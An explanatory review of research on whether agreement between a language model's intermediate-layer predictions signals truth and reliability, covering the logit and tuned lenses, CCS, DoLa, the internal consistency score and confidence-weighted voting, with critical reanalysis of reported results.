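# Consistency between a language model's layers as a signal of truth and reliability

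## How a prediction forms layer by layer, and three kinds of consistency

A large language model produces text one piece at a time. It passes the text so far through a stack of processing stages called layers, then assigns a probability to every piece that might come next. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, has 96 layers. The user sees only the output of the last layer, but every layer produces a list of numbers that anyone with access to the model's internals can inspect. Sometimes the final answer can already be read from these numbers halfway through the stack and stays the same from there, while other times it changes near the end. Since 2020, researchers have done a good deal of work on whether this difference helps predict the answer's reliability, and whether the intermediate numbers contain information about truth that the final text leaves out.

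Two methods often appear in this research. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), which searches a model's internal numbers for a signal that takes opposite values for a statement and its negation, without anyone marking which statements are true. *DoLa* (Chuang, Xie and colleagues, 2023), short for decoding by contrasting layers, picks a model's next word by comparing the last layer's probabilities with those of an earlier layer. The two methods use different signals, although both could be described as "consistency inside the model". Understanding the difference requires knowing how a model forms a prediction.

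### Tokens, hidden states and the residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are words, fragments of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens. The model first converts each token into a vector called its embedding, then passes these vectors through a series of layers. Each layer produces a new vector at every token position, called the token's hidden state at that layer. The largest GPT-2 has 48 layers, and its embeddings and hidden states are each 1,600 numbers long.

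Inside a layer, an attention step copies information from earlier positions in the text to the current one, and a feed-forward network then works on each position separately. Neither step replaces the vector it receives. Each computes an update and adds it on. If $h_\ell$ is the hidden state that enters layer $\ell$, and $F_\ell$ stands for everything the layer computes, then

$$h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + F_\ell(h_\ell).$$

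Elhage, Nanda and colleagues call this running sum the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). At any depth, it equals the original embedding plus the outputs of all earlier layers. They describe it as a communication channel because it computes nothing itself and the layers read from it and write to it. What a layer writes stays there unless a later layer cancels it.

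After the last layer, the model rescales the final vector (normalisation) and multiplies it by a matrix $W_U$. This step, called the unembedding, yields one score, or logit, for each vocabulary entry. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Suppose the text so far is "Is Seattle the capital of Washington State? Answer:". A competent model should put most of its probability on "Yes" and "No", and ideally on "No", since the capital is Olympia.

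### Reading the answer before the last layer

The hidden state has the same length at every depth, so nothing stops a researcher from running the final step early. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2020), in *interpreting GPT*, did this with GPT-2 and named the technique the logit lens:

$$p_\ell = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_\ell)\big).$$

A layer's latent prediction is the most probable token under $p_\ell$. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, derive the logit lens by writing the final hidden state as $h_\ell$ plus the sum of all later updates, then setting that sum to zero. The logit lens therefore shows what the model would predict if the remaining layers added nothing.

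The results on GPT-2 looked surprisingly sensible. nostalgebraist gave the model the abstract of the GPT-3 paper and looked at its top guess at each layer. The earliest layers produced nonsense or words of roughly the right type, a decent guess appeared somewhere in the middle, and the later layers refined it. After "an aut", the top guess in the middle layers was "oreceptor", and the final prediction was "oregressive". After "model with 175", the top guess in the middle layers was "million", and the final prediction was a comma, where the real text had "billion".

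One of the examples shows that a late change in the prediction is not, on its own, a sign of error. The prompt said that sometimes, when people say plasma, they mean a state of matter, and then began a second sentence with "Other times, when people say". GPT-2 found the right continuation, "plasma", but only in the very last layers, although the phrase to copy was already in the prompt. The layers disagreed for most of the way, and the final answer was still right.

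The logit lens need not work. A network could rotate its vector in every layer and still compute the same outputs, which would make every intermediate readout gibberish. nostalgebraist offers two reasons why GPT-2 does not do this. Each layer adds to the stream, so keeping the same coordinate system is easy to learn. Training also usually penalizes large weights, which favours many small changes over one big one. These are only tendencies, so how well the lens works varies from model to model. Even in GPT-2, it exposes only the part of the hidden state that looks like a guess at a token.

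### Where raw readouts mislead

Belrose and colleagues tested the logit lens on other model families and found it unreliable. For GPT-Neo-2.7B, an open model similar in design to GPT-3, it produced no interpretable predictions before layer 21. For BLOOM and OPT 125M, also open models, the top predicted token in more than half the layers was often the input token.

Readouts that look reasonable can still be biased. This can be tested by averaging a layer's probabilities over a large body of text and comparing them with the final layer's average, which an unbiased readout would match for every token. In most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the two averages differed by 4 to 5 bits. By the same measure, the final output of Pythia 160M differs from that of Pythia 12B, a model some 75 times its size, by only 0.0068 bits. The bias has two causes. First, the later layers' updates do not average out to zero,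 so setting them to zero removes a constant that the model relies on. Second, the representation drifts between layers. The same information can lie along different directions at different depths, and a few dimensions have extreme values in some layers but not in others.

This kind of bias can seriously distort agreement scores on yes-no questions. Xie, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Reasoning in Language Models with Internal Consistency*, examined the predictions at each layer of Llama-2-7B on PrOntoQA, a set of logic puzzles in which the model must decide whether a statement about made-up concepts is true, using three steps of deduction. The penultimate layer gave "True" more than 90% of the probability whatever the context. It therefore agrees with the final answer whenever the model answers "True" and disagrees whenever it answers "False", regardless of the puzzle. An agreement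 score that includes such a layer partly reflects which answer the model gave. Xie and colleagues therefore balance the latent predictions across the two possible answers, separately for each layer. This is a sensible fix, but it requires a batch of questions and some idea of how the answers should split. With only one question, we can't tell whether a layer's prediction reflects the puzzle or a fixed bias.

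The tuned lens of Belrose and colleagues is the more general repair. It inserts a small correction for each layer, a matrix $A_\ell$ and a vector $b_\ell$, ahead of the usual final step:

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell).$$

The vector represents the average of the missing updates, and the matrix translates from the layer's coordinates into those of the final layer. With the model frozen, training starts from the logit lens and adjusts $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ to bring the readout as close as possible to the model's final distribution. It runs for 250 steps, and a full set of corrections takes under an hour on one machine with eight A40 GPUs. The resulting readouts predict text better than those of the logit lens and are much less biased. To check that the lens picks up features the model uses, Belrose and colleagues found the directions in the hidden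 state that the lens depended on most and erased them one at a time. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the sizes of the effects on the lens and on the model's output had a rank correlation of 0.89.

The tuned lens learns to match the model's final output, whether that output is right or wrong. This training pulls every layer's readout towards the final one as far as the correction allows, so agreement figures from the tuned lens and the logit lens are not comparable, even on the same model and questions.

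A newer related method is the Jacobian lens, which *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) applies to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Instead of a trained matrix, it uses an average derivative, $J_\ell = \mathbb{E}[\partial h_{\mathrm{final}}/\partial h_\ell]$, which measures how a small change in the hidden state at layer $\ell$ shifts the final hidden state at the current and later positions, averaged over a thousand prompts. The usual final step then runs on $J_\ell h_\ell$ and produces a list of words that the hidden state makes the model more likely to produce, now or later. In one example, the prompt told the model to count to five and introspect deeply. The middle layers yielded "halfway" and "done", which occur in neither the prompt nor the reply, and the readout switched to the predicted next token only in the last few layers. In roughly the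 first third of the model, the readout was mostly noise. A simple count of agreeing layers is therefore harder to interpret, because a middle layer whose readout differs from the final answer may hold a rival answer, a remark about the task, or nothing legible.

### Measuring how far two readouts differ

The simplest comparison between two layers checks whether their top tokens match. It is crude. If one layer splits "Yes" and "No" 51 to 49 and another 49 to 51, the comparison records a disagreement; 51 to 49 against 99 to 1 counts as agreement. The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) compares the whole distributions. For two distributions $P$ and $Q$, take their average $M = (P+Q)/2$ and compute

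$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q) = \tfrac12 \sum_i P_i \log_2\frac{P_i}{M_i} + \tfrac12 \sum_i Q_i \log_2\frac{Q_i}{M_i}.$$

Each of the two sums is a Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the quantity used for the bias figures above. KL divergence depends on which distribution comes first and becomes infinite when the second gives zero probability to something the first allows, but averaging removes both problems.

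Suppose a vocabulary has two tokens, "Yes" and "No". An early layer gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the last layer gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The average distribution is 0.85 and 0.15, and the JSD is about 0.014 bits. If the early layer gives 0.1 and 0.9 instead, the average is 0.5 and 0.5, and the JSD rises to about 0.53 bits. The JSD ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 bit for distributions that share no tokens.

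### Probes

The lenses translate a hidden state into tokens. A probe translates it into the answer to a question of the researcher's choosing. It is a small classifier that takes hidden states as input while the model stays unchanged, and the usual version is linear:

$$p = \sigma(\theta \cdot h + b),$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. To build a probe for truth, one collects the hidden states of many statements with known labels and fits $\theta$ and $b$ so that true statements score high and false ones low. CCS fits a probe of the same form without the labels.

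Xie and colleagues trained labelled probes of this kind on Llama-2-7B, one for each layer at the end of each reasoning step, to separate true from false propositions in PrOntoQA. Probe accuracy rose as the model wrote out more of its reasoning. At the last two steps, accuracy diverged between the middle and later layers. They take this as a hint that the later layers do not fully keep or use the information in the middle layers.

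That reading slightly overstates what a probe can show. A successful probe shows that the information can be extracted, but it doesn't show that the model uses it, as Xie and colleagues point out. A probe can also rely on a feature that merely accompanies the label in the training data. They therefore switch to the logit lens for their actual measure, because it at least applies the model's own output step.

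### Three kinds of consistency

The Seattle question shows how many different things can go by the name of consistency. The numbers in this illustration are invented.

Layer agreement is the share of intermediate layers whose latent prediction matches the model's final answer. To measure it, a researcher gives the model a question once and reads the latent prediction at every layer. For example, if layers 1 to 20 of a 32-layer model give "Yes", and layers 21 to 31 and the final layer give "No", then 11 of the 31 intermediate layers match the final answer, or about 35%. Xie and colleagues use this share as a confidence score and call it internal consistency.

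Negation consistency needs two inputs but only one layer. The researcher completes the question once with "Yes" and once with "No" (a contrast pair), takes the hidden state of each version at the same layer, and runs the same probe on both. Exactly one version is true, so the two probabilities should add up to one. A probe that gives 0.2 to the "Yes" version and 0.8 to the "No" version passes. One that gives 0.7 and 0.8 fails because it rates both versions as probably true. A probe that gives 0.5 to both passes without favoring either answer, which is why CCS also rewards confidence. A confident probe can still pass with the wrong answer, for example by giving 0.8 to "Yes" and 0.2 to "No" when the correct answer is "No".

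Self-consistency compares only finished answers, so it doesn't require access to hidden states. The model answers the question ten times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and writes out its reasoning each time. Seven runs end in "No" and three in "Yes", so the majority answer, "No", is chosen. The gains can be large. The survey *Internal Consistency and Self-Feedback in Large Language Models* (Liang, Song and colleagues, 2024) cites an improvement of about 17.9% on GSM8K, a standard set of school mathematics problems.

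These measurements can disagree on the same question, and they can also all show perfect consistency on a wrong answer. If a model has picked up the common belief that the biggest city in a state is its capital, every layer after the noisy early ones may decode to "Yes", all ten runs may end in "Yes", and a probe may give 0.9 to the "Yes" version and 0.1 to the "No" version.

CCS uses negation consistency. Burns and colleagues take hidden states from the last layer by default. The middle layers worked better for some models, but each probe still uses only one layer, so CCS never compares layers. DoLa uses disagreement between layers on one input. It picks the layer, from a set of earlier ones, whose readout has the highest JSD from the last layer's, then favours tokens whose probability rises between that layer and the last. Chuang and colleagues also use an example about Washington State.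 The probability of "Seattle", a plausible-sounding answer, hardly changes across layers, while that of "Olympia" rises in the upper layers, so DoLa favours "Olympia".

Neither CCS nor DoLa measures logical consistency across layers in the literal sense. That would require extracting a claim from layer 10 and another from layer 20, then checking whether they contradict each other. CCS applies a rule of logic, but only within one layer. DoLa compares layers using JSD, which involves no logic and doesn't account for relationships between tokens, so the divergence would be large between a layer that favours "No" and one that favours "Nope".

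Xie and colleagues treat disagreement between layers as a warning sign, whereas DoLa, the method from Chuang and colleagues, uses it as a source of useful information. In LLaMA-7B, Chuang and colleagues saw that readouts for function words such as "was" and "the" settled by the middle layers, while those for names and dates kept changing until near the top. The two views are compatible if the tokens that carry facts are the ones the model both computes late and most often gets wrong, but neither paper tests this conjecture. Low agreement on a date may only reflect that it is a date, so a fair comparison would be with other dates.

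Liang and colleagues classify consistency differently. They use "internal consistency" as an umbrella term, much broader than the score of the same name, and divide it into response, decoding and latent consistency. They call these levels "layers", meaning stages of expression (whole answers, choices of single tokens, and activity inside the network) rather than network layers. DoLa falls under decoding because it changes how the model picks tokens, and CCS falls under latent because it works on hidden states. This is a reasonable way to sort methods by where they intervene, but it does not separate the signals they use, since DoLa gets its decoding signal from the latent level.

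A small experiment in the survey shows that the levels can disagree. Liang and colleagues asked Llama3-8B-Instruct to count the full stops in a short string of punctuation. Five sampled answers with written reasoning gave 5, 3, 3, 3 and 3. Five decoding strategies, with the first choice of token as the answer, gave 4, 4, 3, 4 and 4. For the latent level, they switched off all but one attention head (one of the parallel units of an attention step) in a given layer and read the top token. Six such settings, from the bottom of the network to the top, gave 0, 0, 5, 4, 4 and 4. The experiment covers only one question with one prompt, but the sampled answers mostly agree on 3 and the decoding strategies mostly agree on 4. Only one count can be correct, so at least one level was mostly consistent but wrong.

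### Three things a signal might be tracking

"Truth" and "reliability" can also refer to three different things. The first is whether a claim is true, which doesn't depend on any model. For example, Seattle is not the capital of Washington. The second is whether the model's output is correct for a particular prompt. The third is what the model represents as true, meaning whether its hidden states separate the claims it treats as true from other claims, regardless of what it outputs.

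The truth, a model's internal representation and its output can differ in ordinary situations. If a few wrongly answered questions precede the Seattle question, a model that tends to continue text in the same style may incorrectly write "Yes", even though its hidden states may still mark the claim as false. This case motivates Burns and colleagues, who note that a model trained to imitate people can reproduce their misconceptions, and that one trained to get high ratings from people can produce errors the raters do not catch. A model with the misconception about big cities both writes "Yes" and represents "Yes", so even a perfect readout of its internal state would give the wrong answer. A model can also answer correctly without representing the answer, for example if it always leans towards "No" and the answer happens to be no.

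The goal of layer agreement and DoLa is correct outputs, which a benchmark with answer labels tests directly. CCS is meant to find what the model represents. Nobody has labels for that, so Burns and colleagues also score their probe against the true answers, which is a fair test only where the model knows them. They name two conditions: the model must be capable of judging the input, and it must actually do so while processing the text. They say it is unclear when these conditions hold. A poor score could therefore mean that the probe missed what the model represents or that there was nothing in the model to find. A good score shows that the probe found something that matches the labels, but this may not be the model's own marker of truth.

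Liang and colleagues propose a hypothesis linking consistency to truth, which they call "Consistency Is (Almost) Correctness". They argue that because training text is mostly right, making a model more consistent strengthens both right and wrong content, but more of the right. They do not claim that consistency implies correctness, and they expect the effect to fail on problems outside the training data. Even if the hypothesis holds, it applies only on average, and it helps least on questions where the training text leans towards the wrong answer. On those questions, a model is likely to be both consistent and mistaken.

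## Layer agreement as a measure of confidence

Layer agreement can serve as a confidence score only if right and wrong answers form differently inside the model. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) deliberately caused models to make errors, examined the predictions at every layer, and found a case where right and wrong answers do form differently.

### Right in the middle, wrong at the end

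The tasks were text classification, such as sorting news articles into World, Sports, Business and Science. Each prompt contained up to 40 solved examples, called demonstrations, followed by a new text to classify. The demonstrations had correct labels in one condition and labels shifted by one category in the other, so that all World articles were labeled "Sports", all Sports articles "Business", and so on. A model that copies this pattern gives a specific wrong answer for each category, which makes copying easy to distinguish from other errors.

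Halawi and colleagues ran the experiment on 14 datasets with 11 models of 410 million to 20 billion parameters. GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, was 28 percentage points less accurate with 40 false demonstrations than with 40 correct ones. On tasks with more than two classes, it increasingly chose the label that fit the false pattern.

Under the logit lens, prompts with correct demonstrations and prompts with false ones gave similar accuracy in the early layers. After a critical layer, accuracy kept rising with correct demonstrations but fell with false ones, a pattern Halawi and colleagues call overthinking. In GPT-J, the two accuracies diverged between layers 13 and 14 on all but two datasets. Stopping the model after layer 16 of 28 raised its average accuracy from 37.4% to 47.7% with false demonstrations and lowered it by 1.5 points with correct ones.

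The size of the effect varies a lot. The same kind of cut raised accuracy by 2.7 points in GPT-2 XL and 0.9 in GPT-NeoX-20B, with a standard error of about 1.5 on each accuracy figure. Llama-2-7B did better at layer 19 than at its last layer on all 14 datasets. It had much more training relative to its size than the other models, so undertraining does not explain the pattern. When the labels for film reviews were "A" and "B" instead of "Positive" and "Negative", the intermediate layers no longer beat chance under false demonstrations. Their better predictions therefore depended on what the label words mean, so the models were not simply learning new names for the classes.

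The experiment compares accuracy averaged over whole datasets, under prompts full of consistently wrong labels. To use layer disagreement as a confidence score, we would also need to know whether disagreement on a single ordinary question makes the answer less likely to be right.

### Disagreement during reasoning

Xie and colleagues studied that problem in chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out its steps before it answers. They started from the gap in probe accuracy between the middle and later layers of Llama-2-7B on PrOntoQA. They prompted the model with four solved puzzles and generated its reasoning with greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token. They then fitted a separate logistic regression for each layer at the last token of each sentence, using 80% of the puzzles for fitting and 20% for testing.

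This is weak evidence that information gets lost between the middle and later layers. The main experiments use 500 PrOntoQA puzzles. If the probes used the same set, each accuracy figure rests on 100 test puzzles and has a standard error of up to five points. Llama-2-7B's greedy answers after written reasoning are also right only 51.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That would fit a model whose later layers fail to use what its middle layers have computed, but it is a poor basis for conclusions about models that can do the task.

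### The internal consistency score

To turn the observation into a score, Xie and colleagues apply the logit lens at the answer token, after the reasoning is complete. Every question has "True" or "False" as its answer, so they take each layer's probabilities for those two words and rescale them to add up to one. To correct for the penultimate layer, which favours "True" on every puzzle, they find each layer's median probability of "True" over the whole dataset and count the layer as predicting "True" when its probability is at or above that median. If a layer gives "True" 0.91, 0.93, 0.97 and 0.99 on four puzzles, the median is 0.95, so the layer counts as predicting "False" on the first two and "True" on the last two.

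The fix needs balanced answers, so Xie and colleagues made every dataset half true and half false. The fix also extracts an answer from layers that may not contain one. *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration* (2026) applies the logit lens to models that classify news as fake or real, and reports that the top token in the middle layers is often an ordinary word rather than an answer letter. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) confirms that the top predictions of early layers are also hard to trust.

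After balancing, a layer whose readout is unrelated to the question still matches the final answer half the time. Ten such layers out of 31 would add about 0.16 to the average score. That contribution would vary by chance by about 0.05 from one question to the next, even if the ten layers varied independently.

For a model with $L$ layers, the score is

$$\mathrm{IC} = \frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L-1}\mathbb{1}\{\hat y^{\ell}=\hat y^{L}\},$$

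where $\hat y^{\ell}$ is the latent prediction at layer $\ell$, $\hat y^{L}$ is the final answer, and the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the two match and 0 otherwise.

In one of the paper's examples, Mistral-7B answers a PrOntoQA puzzle, and a correct reasoning path scores higher than an incorrect one. The puzzle states that Polly is a jompus, jompuses are tumpuses, tumpuses are yumpuses, and no yumpus is amenable. It also states that impuses are amenable. The model must judge whether Polly is amenable. One sampled path follows the chain and correctly ends in "False", with a score of 0.875. Another asserts that jompuses are impuses, which the puzzle does not state, and ends in "True", with a score of 0.656.

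These two scores are exactly 28/32 and 21/32. Mistral-7B has 32 layers, so the formula should divide by 31, but no whole number of layers out of 31 gives either score. The calculation must therefore have used 32 readouts. The extra one could be the last layer, which always matches itself, or the embedding before the first layer. Xie and colleagues do not say which. If it is the last layer, the paths match on 27 and 20 of the 31 intermediate layers, and the formula gives 0.871 and 0.645. The scores differ by seven readouts in either case, so the ranking does not change, but anyone who recomputes them from the formula will get slightly different numbers.

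Xie and colleagues find that, averaged over all their models and datasets, wrong answers have lower scores than right ones, and accuracy rises with the score. They show this with histograms and a calibration plot but report no AUROC, so it is hard to tell how well the score would identify individual errors. In a task with two possible answers, a layer that disagrees with the final answer is right exactly when the final answer is wrong. Layers sometimes disagree with right final answers too, as in the "plasma" example from GPT-2.

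Written reasoning improves a model's accuracy but lowers its internal consistency. If someone asked a model the same question with and without written reasoning and kept the answer with the higher consistency score, they would tend to keep the less accurate kind. Comparing scores is therefore meaningful only for answers that the model produced in the same way.

### Weighting votes by agreement

Self-consistency gives every sampled path one vote. Xie and colleagues give each path a vote equal to its internal consistency score:

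$$\hat a = \arg\max_a \sum_{k=1}^{40} \mathrm{IC}_k\,\mathbb{1}\{a_k=a\},$$

where $a_k$ is the answer of path $k$. The 40 paths come from sampling with some randomness (temperature 0.7), and the answer with the largest total wins.

The weights can change the result only when the plain vote is already close, as the Polly puzzle illustrates. The highest and lowest path scores on that question were 0.875 and 0.656, so no path counts for more than 4/3 as much as another. Even if every correct path had the top score and every wrong path the bottom one, the correct answer would need at least 18 of the 40 votes to beat a wrong answer that got the rest.

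*Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025) describes a more flexible weighted vote. The method uses the model's own assessment of each path as the score and adds a temperature setting that controls how much the scores matter relative to the number of votes. At a very high temperature, it becomes a plain majority vote. Internal consistency has no such setting, so a narrow range of scores produces a narrow range of weights.

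Xie and colleagues tested Llama-2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters, Mistral-7B, and Mixtral-8×7B, a larger model from the Mistral series. BoolQ has 2,474 yes-no questions about a passage, and the other three datasets have 500 questions each. In CoinFlip, the model reads about a series of coin flips and must say whether the coin is still heads up. ProofWriter resembles PrOntoQA but uses real words instead of invented ones. Besides chain-of-thought prompting, they tried least-to-most prompting, in which the model breaks a question into easier sub-questions and answers them in order.

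They compare the weighted vote with one greedy answer, the plain majority vote, and a vote weighted by final-layer confidence. The last method weights each path by the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely answer tokens. Computing this gap doesn't require intermediate layers. The accuracies below are percentages averaged over the four datasets.

| Model | Prompting | Greedy | Majority vote | Margin-weighted | Agreement-weighted | Learned layer weights |
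|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Chain of thought | 60.6 | 61.8 | 62.2 | 62.4 | 63.8 |
| Llama-2-13B | Chain of thought | 67.9 | 68.9 | 69.9 | 70.6 | 71.2 |
| Mistral-7B | Chain of thought | 71.2 | 74.6 | 74.9 | 76.1 | 76.8 |
| Mixtral-8×7B | Chain of thought | 76.8 | 79.6 | 80.1 | 80.6 | 81.1 |
| Llama-2-7B | Least-to-most | 63.8 | 69.8 | 70.3 | 71.0 | 73.4 |
| Llama-2-13B | Least-to-most | 73.5 | 79.1 | 79.6 | 79.4 | 80.8 |
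| Mistral-7B | Least-to-most | 74.6 | 78.4 | 79.2 | 79.1 | 81.2 |
| Mixtral-8×7B | Least-to-most | 78.7 | 83.1 | 83.6 | 83.2 | 84.4 |

Xie and colleagues report improvements of 1.8% to 4.9% across models. These figures match the gains over greedy decoding with chain-of-thought prompting, which range from 1.8 points for Llama-2-7B to 4.9 for Mistral-7B. This comparison favors their method, because much of the gain comes from sampling 40 answers instead of one, which plain self-consistency also does. Compared with self-consistency's unweighted majority vote, weighting answers by layer agreement adds 0.6 to 1.7 points with chain-of-thought prompting and 0.1 to 1.2 with least-to-most prompting.

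The margin is the more important comparison because it is also a confidence score and is simpler to compute. With chain of thought, agreement weights score 0.2 to 1.2 points higher than the margin. With least-to-most prompting, the margin scores 0.1 to 0.4 points higher on three of the four models, and agreement scores higher only on Llama-2-7B.

The results for single datasets are less uniform than the averages. Across 32 combinations of model, dataset and prompting method, agreement weighting beats the plain majority in 23, ties in 7 and loses in 2. Against the margin, it wins in 17, ties in 6 and loses in 9. Its largest leads over the margin, 3.2 and 3.0 points, both come from ProofWriter with chain of thought, on Mistral-7B and Mixtral. On a dataset of 500 questions, one point is five questions. The accuracies are averages over ten random seeds, which reduces the noise from sampling the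 paths but not from the choice of questions, and Xie and colleagues give no error bars for them. Agreement weighting seems likely to have a small benefit over the plain majority, but a benefit over final-layer confidence is much less certain.

### Which layers to count

The formula gives noisy early layers the same weight as informative late ones. Xie and colleagues therefore learned one weight per layer from 500 held-out questions for each dataset. The learned weights add 0.5 to 1.4 points with chain of thought and 1.2 to 2.4 with least-to-most prompting. With these weights, agreement beats the margin on average for every model and both prompting methods, by 0.8 to 3.1 points.

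This is the best result in the paper, but it relies on training with held-out questions, and the score's main advantage was that it needed no training. A fairer test would also have used those questions to tune the weight given to the margin.

They then applied the weights from PrOntoQA to the other three datasets. Accuracy on each was within 0.2 points of what that dataset's own weights achieved, so the most useful layers seem to depend mostly on the model, at least among true-or-false tasks. Oddly, this works even for Llama-2-7B, which gets PrOntoQA right only about half the time with chain of thought. The weights may mostly reduce the influence of layers that the lens cannot read, rather than identify the layers where reasoning succeeds or fails. Weights fitted on any of these tasks could do that. *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration* is consistent with this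 explanation, since it locates the informative signal in the upper layers, where answer letters reach the top of the readout.

### A proposed cause

Xie and colleagues suggest that written reasoning makes layers disagree because some layers process the reasoning and different ones determine the answer. They examined the two parts of a layer separately in Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B.

They measured the attention weight from the answer token to the premises, the question and the written reasoning, averaged over all heads in each layer. In the middle layers, much of the weight was on the question and the reasoning.

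For the feed-forward networks, they used the fact that such a network writes a weighted sum of fixed vectors into the residual stream:

$$\mathrm{FFN}(x)=\sum_i m_i(x)\,v_i.$$

The value vectors $v_i$ are part of the trained model, and the coefficients $m_i$ depend on the input. Xie and colleagues trained a probe on the last hidden state to predict whether the model would output "True" or "False", with 93.6% to 97.6% accuracy. Of the value vectors in all layers, the 0.1% closest to the probe's direction clustered in the later layers. They argue that middle layers gather the relevant information from the reasoning, while later feed-forward networks push towards an answer without making full use of it.

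The evidence is only correlational. A value vector can point in the right direction but contribute almost nothing because its coefficient is near zero on the question at hand. Belrose and colleagues also showed that representations drift between layers, so a probe trained on the last hidden state may be closer to value vectors from nearby layers for that reason alone. Some of the examples also fit poorly. Xie and colleagues list eight value vectors as among the closest to the probe for Llama-2-7B on PrOntoQA, and six of them are in layers 14 to 18, the middle of the 32-layer model.

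Halawi and colleagues had stronger evidence for a different cause, because they switched components off. When the demonstrations were false, removing only the attention heads in GPT-J's late layers raised average accuracy from 37.4% to 47.6%, almost exactly as much as removing the late layers entirely. Removing only the late feed-forward networks raised it to 38.0%. They then removed the five heads that attend most strongly to the labels of earlier examples from the same class as the new text. This reduced the accuracy gap between correct and false demonstrations by 38.9% on average, while removing five random heads barely helped.

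The attention and feed-forward explanations may both be right, since they concern different errors. Copying a false label requires moving information from earlier in the prompt, which only attention can do. Errors in a chain of deduction may arise in some other way. But the feed-forward explanation still needs to be tested the way Halawi and colleagues tested the attention one. This would mean switching off the suspected parts during chain-of-thought reasoning and checking whether the layers agree more and the answers improve.

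### Tests on other models

The results for internal consistency date from 2024 and come from models that are now old, tested on single-word answers. It isn't obvious how to extend the score to an answer of several tokens, such as a long number or a sentence, because each token has its own latent predictions, and most of those predictions may concern spelling or grammar.

*On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics* (Kim, Yoo and Oh, 2025) is the closest thing to a replication. It tested five models, including Llama-3-8B and Mistral-Nemo, on 11 datasets of multiple-choice questions with one-letter answers. It measured prediction depth, the first layer from which the model's top answer stays the same through the final layer. This resembles internal consistency but ignores earlier layers that match the final answer. If a model predicts "No" in layers 1 to 10, "Yes" in layers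 11 to 20 and "No" from layer 21 on, the prediction depth is 21, while internal consistency also counts the first ten layers as matches.

Wrong answers tended to settle later, but only slightly. Kim and colleagues' table lists 85 correlations between error and prediction depth, with some datasets tested both with and without a supporting passage. Of these, 81 (95%) are positive and 58 (68%) are below 0.3, though the paper's text gives 97% and 80%. A correlation of 0.3 means that depth accounts for about 9% of the variation in correctness. The highest correlation is 0.48. On BoolQ with its passages, the only dataset and format that Xie and colleagues also used, the correlations range from −0.08 to 0.23.

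Kim and colleagues conclude that models commit to an answer at similar layers whether they are right or wrong. Their use of the tuned lens may account for some of that similarity, because this lens is trained to match the final output and could hide some disagreement between layers. They also found that the difference in commitment depth between right and wrong answers was larger on datasets where a model did better. This trend was statistically significant in only two of the five models and absent in the two largest.

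A consistent difference in their results is that, after the jump at which a model settles on its answer, the probability of that answer stays lower when the answer is wrong. This is a difference in ordinary confidence, and it can still be seen at the last layer. Liu, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Alleviating Hallucination in Reasoning Tasks with Training-Free Uncertainty-Guided Steering*, found something similar in Llama-3.2-1B on the mathematics problems of GSM8K. Their score measures how closely a layer's hidden state aligns with the unembedding vector of that layer's top token. The scores for right and wrong answers already differed two layers before the last, but differed most at the last layer.

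The final layer can help separate right answers from wrong ones even when the model looks certain. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) tests this on answers to which the model gives at least 95% probability. Agreement between sampled answers was close to guessing, with an AUROC of 0.535 for Mistral-7B and 0.516 for Qwen-8B. The entropy of the final layer, which measures how widely the probability spreads over the vocabulary, reached 0.686 and 0.732. These figures are modest, but the entropy takes only a single pass through the model, so any layer agreement score should have to outperform it.

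Even a good confidence score may barely improve a majority vote. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested seven ways of weighting votes by confidence on eight open models and five benchmarks of mathematics and multiple-choice questions, with eight sampled answers per question. None of the 280 combinations beat the plain majority vote after correction for the number of tests. The weighted and plain votes picked the same answer 98.5% of the time, and the weighted vote was right in 56.3% of the remaining cases. The study did not test layer agreement, so it does not refute the gains that Xie and colleagues report. But like the arithmetic of the Polly puzzle, it gives a reason to expect small gains.

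Althoubi also found that the meaning of a confidence signal can reverse within one model. Qwen3-8B can answer with or without a written chain of reasoning, using the same weights. A higher probability for the answer predicted that it was right when reasoning was off, but wrong when reasoning was on. Internal consistency already shifts with the prompting method, so a threshold chosen in one mode may not work in another. *Deep Hidden Cognition Facilitates Reliable Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) trains a confidence predictor directly on a model's activations during reasoning, so the data determine which parts of the network to use and whether their signals predict a right or wrong answer.

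## Error detectors trained on differences between layers

Internal consistency gives every matching layer the same weight and assumes that more matches mean a more reliable answer. A classifier trained on answers marked right or wrong needs neither assumption. It can learn that a mismatch at layer 28 predicts an error, that a mismatch at layer 5 is uninformative, or even that agreement at some layer predicts an error. But training on labels improves almost any confidence score, so a detector that beats an unlabelled score may do so only because of the labels. A fair test compares the detector with classifiers trained on the same labels but using simpler signals, such as the model's final probability or the hidden state of a single layer.

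### Three designs

Subramani, Eisner and colleagues (2025), in *MICE for CATs*, built a detector for errors in tool calls, the commands a model issues to other software. A wrong call can do damage. In one of their examples, a user asks to remove one file and the model issues a command that erases the file system. The detector, MICE (model-internal confidence estimators), takes a finished call and applies the logit lens at every layer and token position, so each intermediate layer yields a string as long as the call. Each string is then compared with the real call using BERTScore, a similarity score that uses a separate language model to match tokens by their meaning in context. This avoids the difficulty of counting matches in an answer of several tokens.

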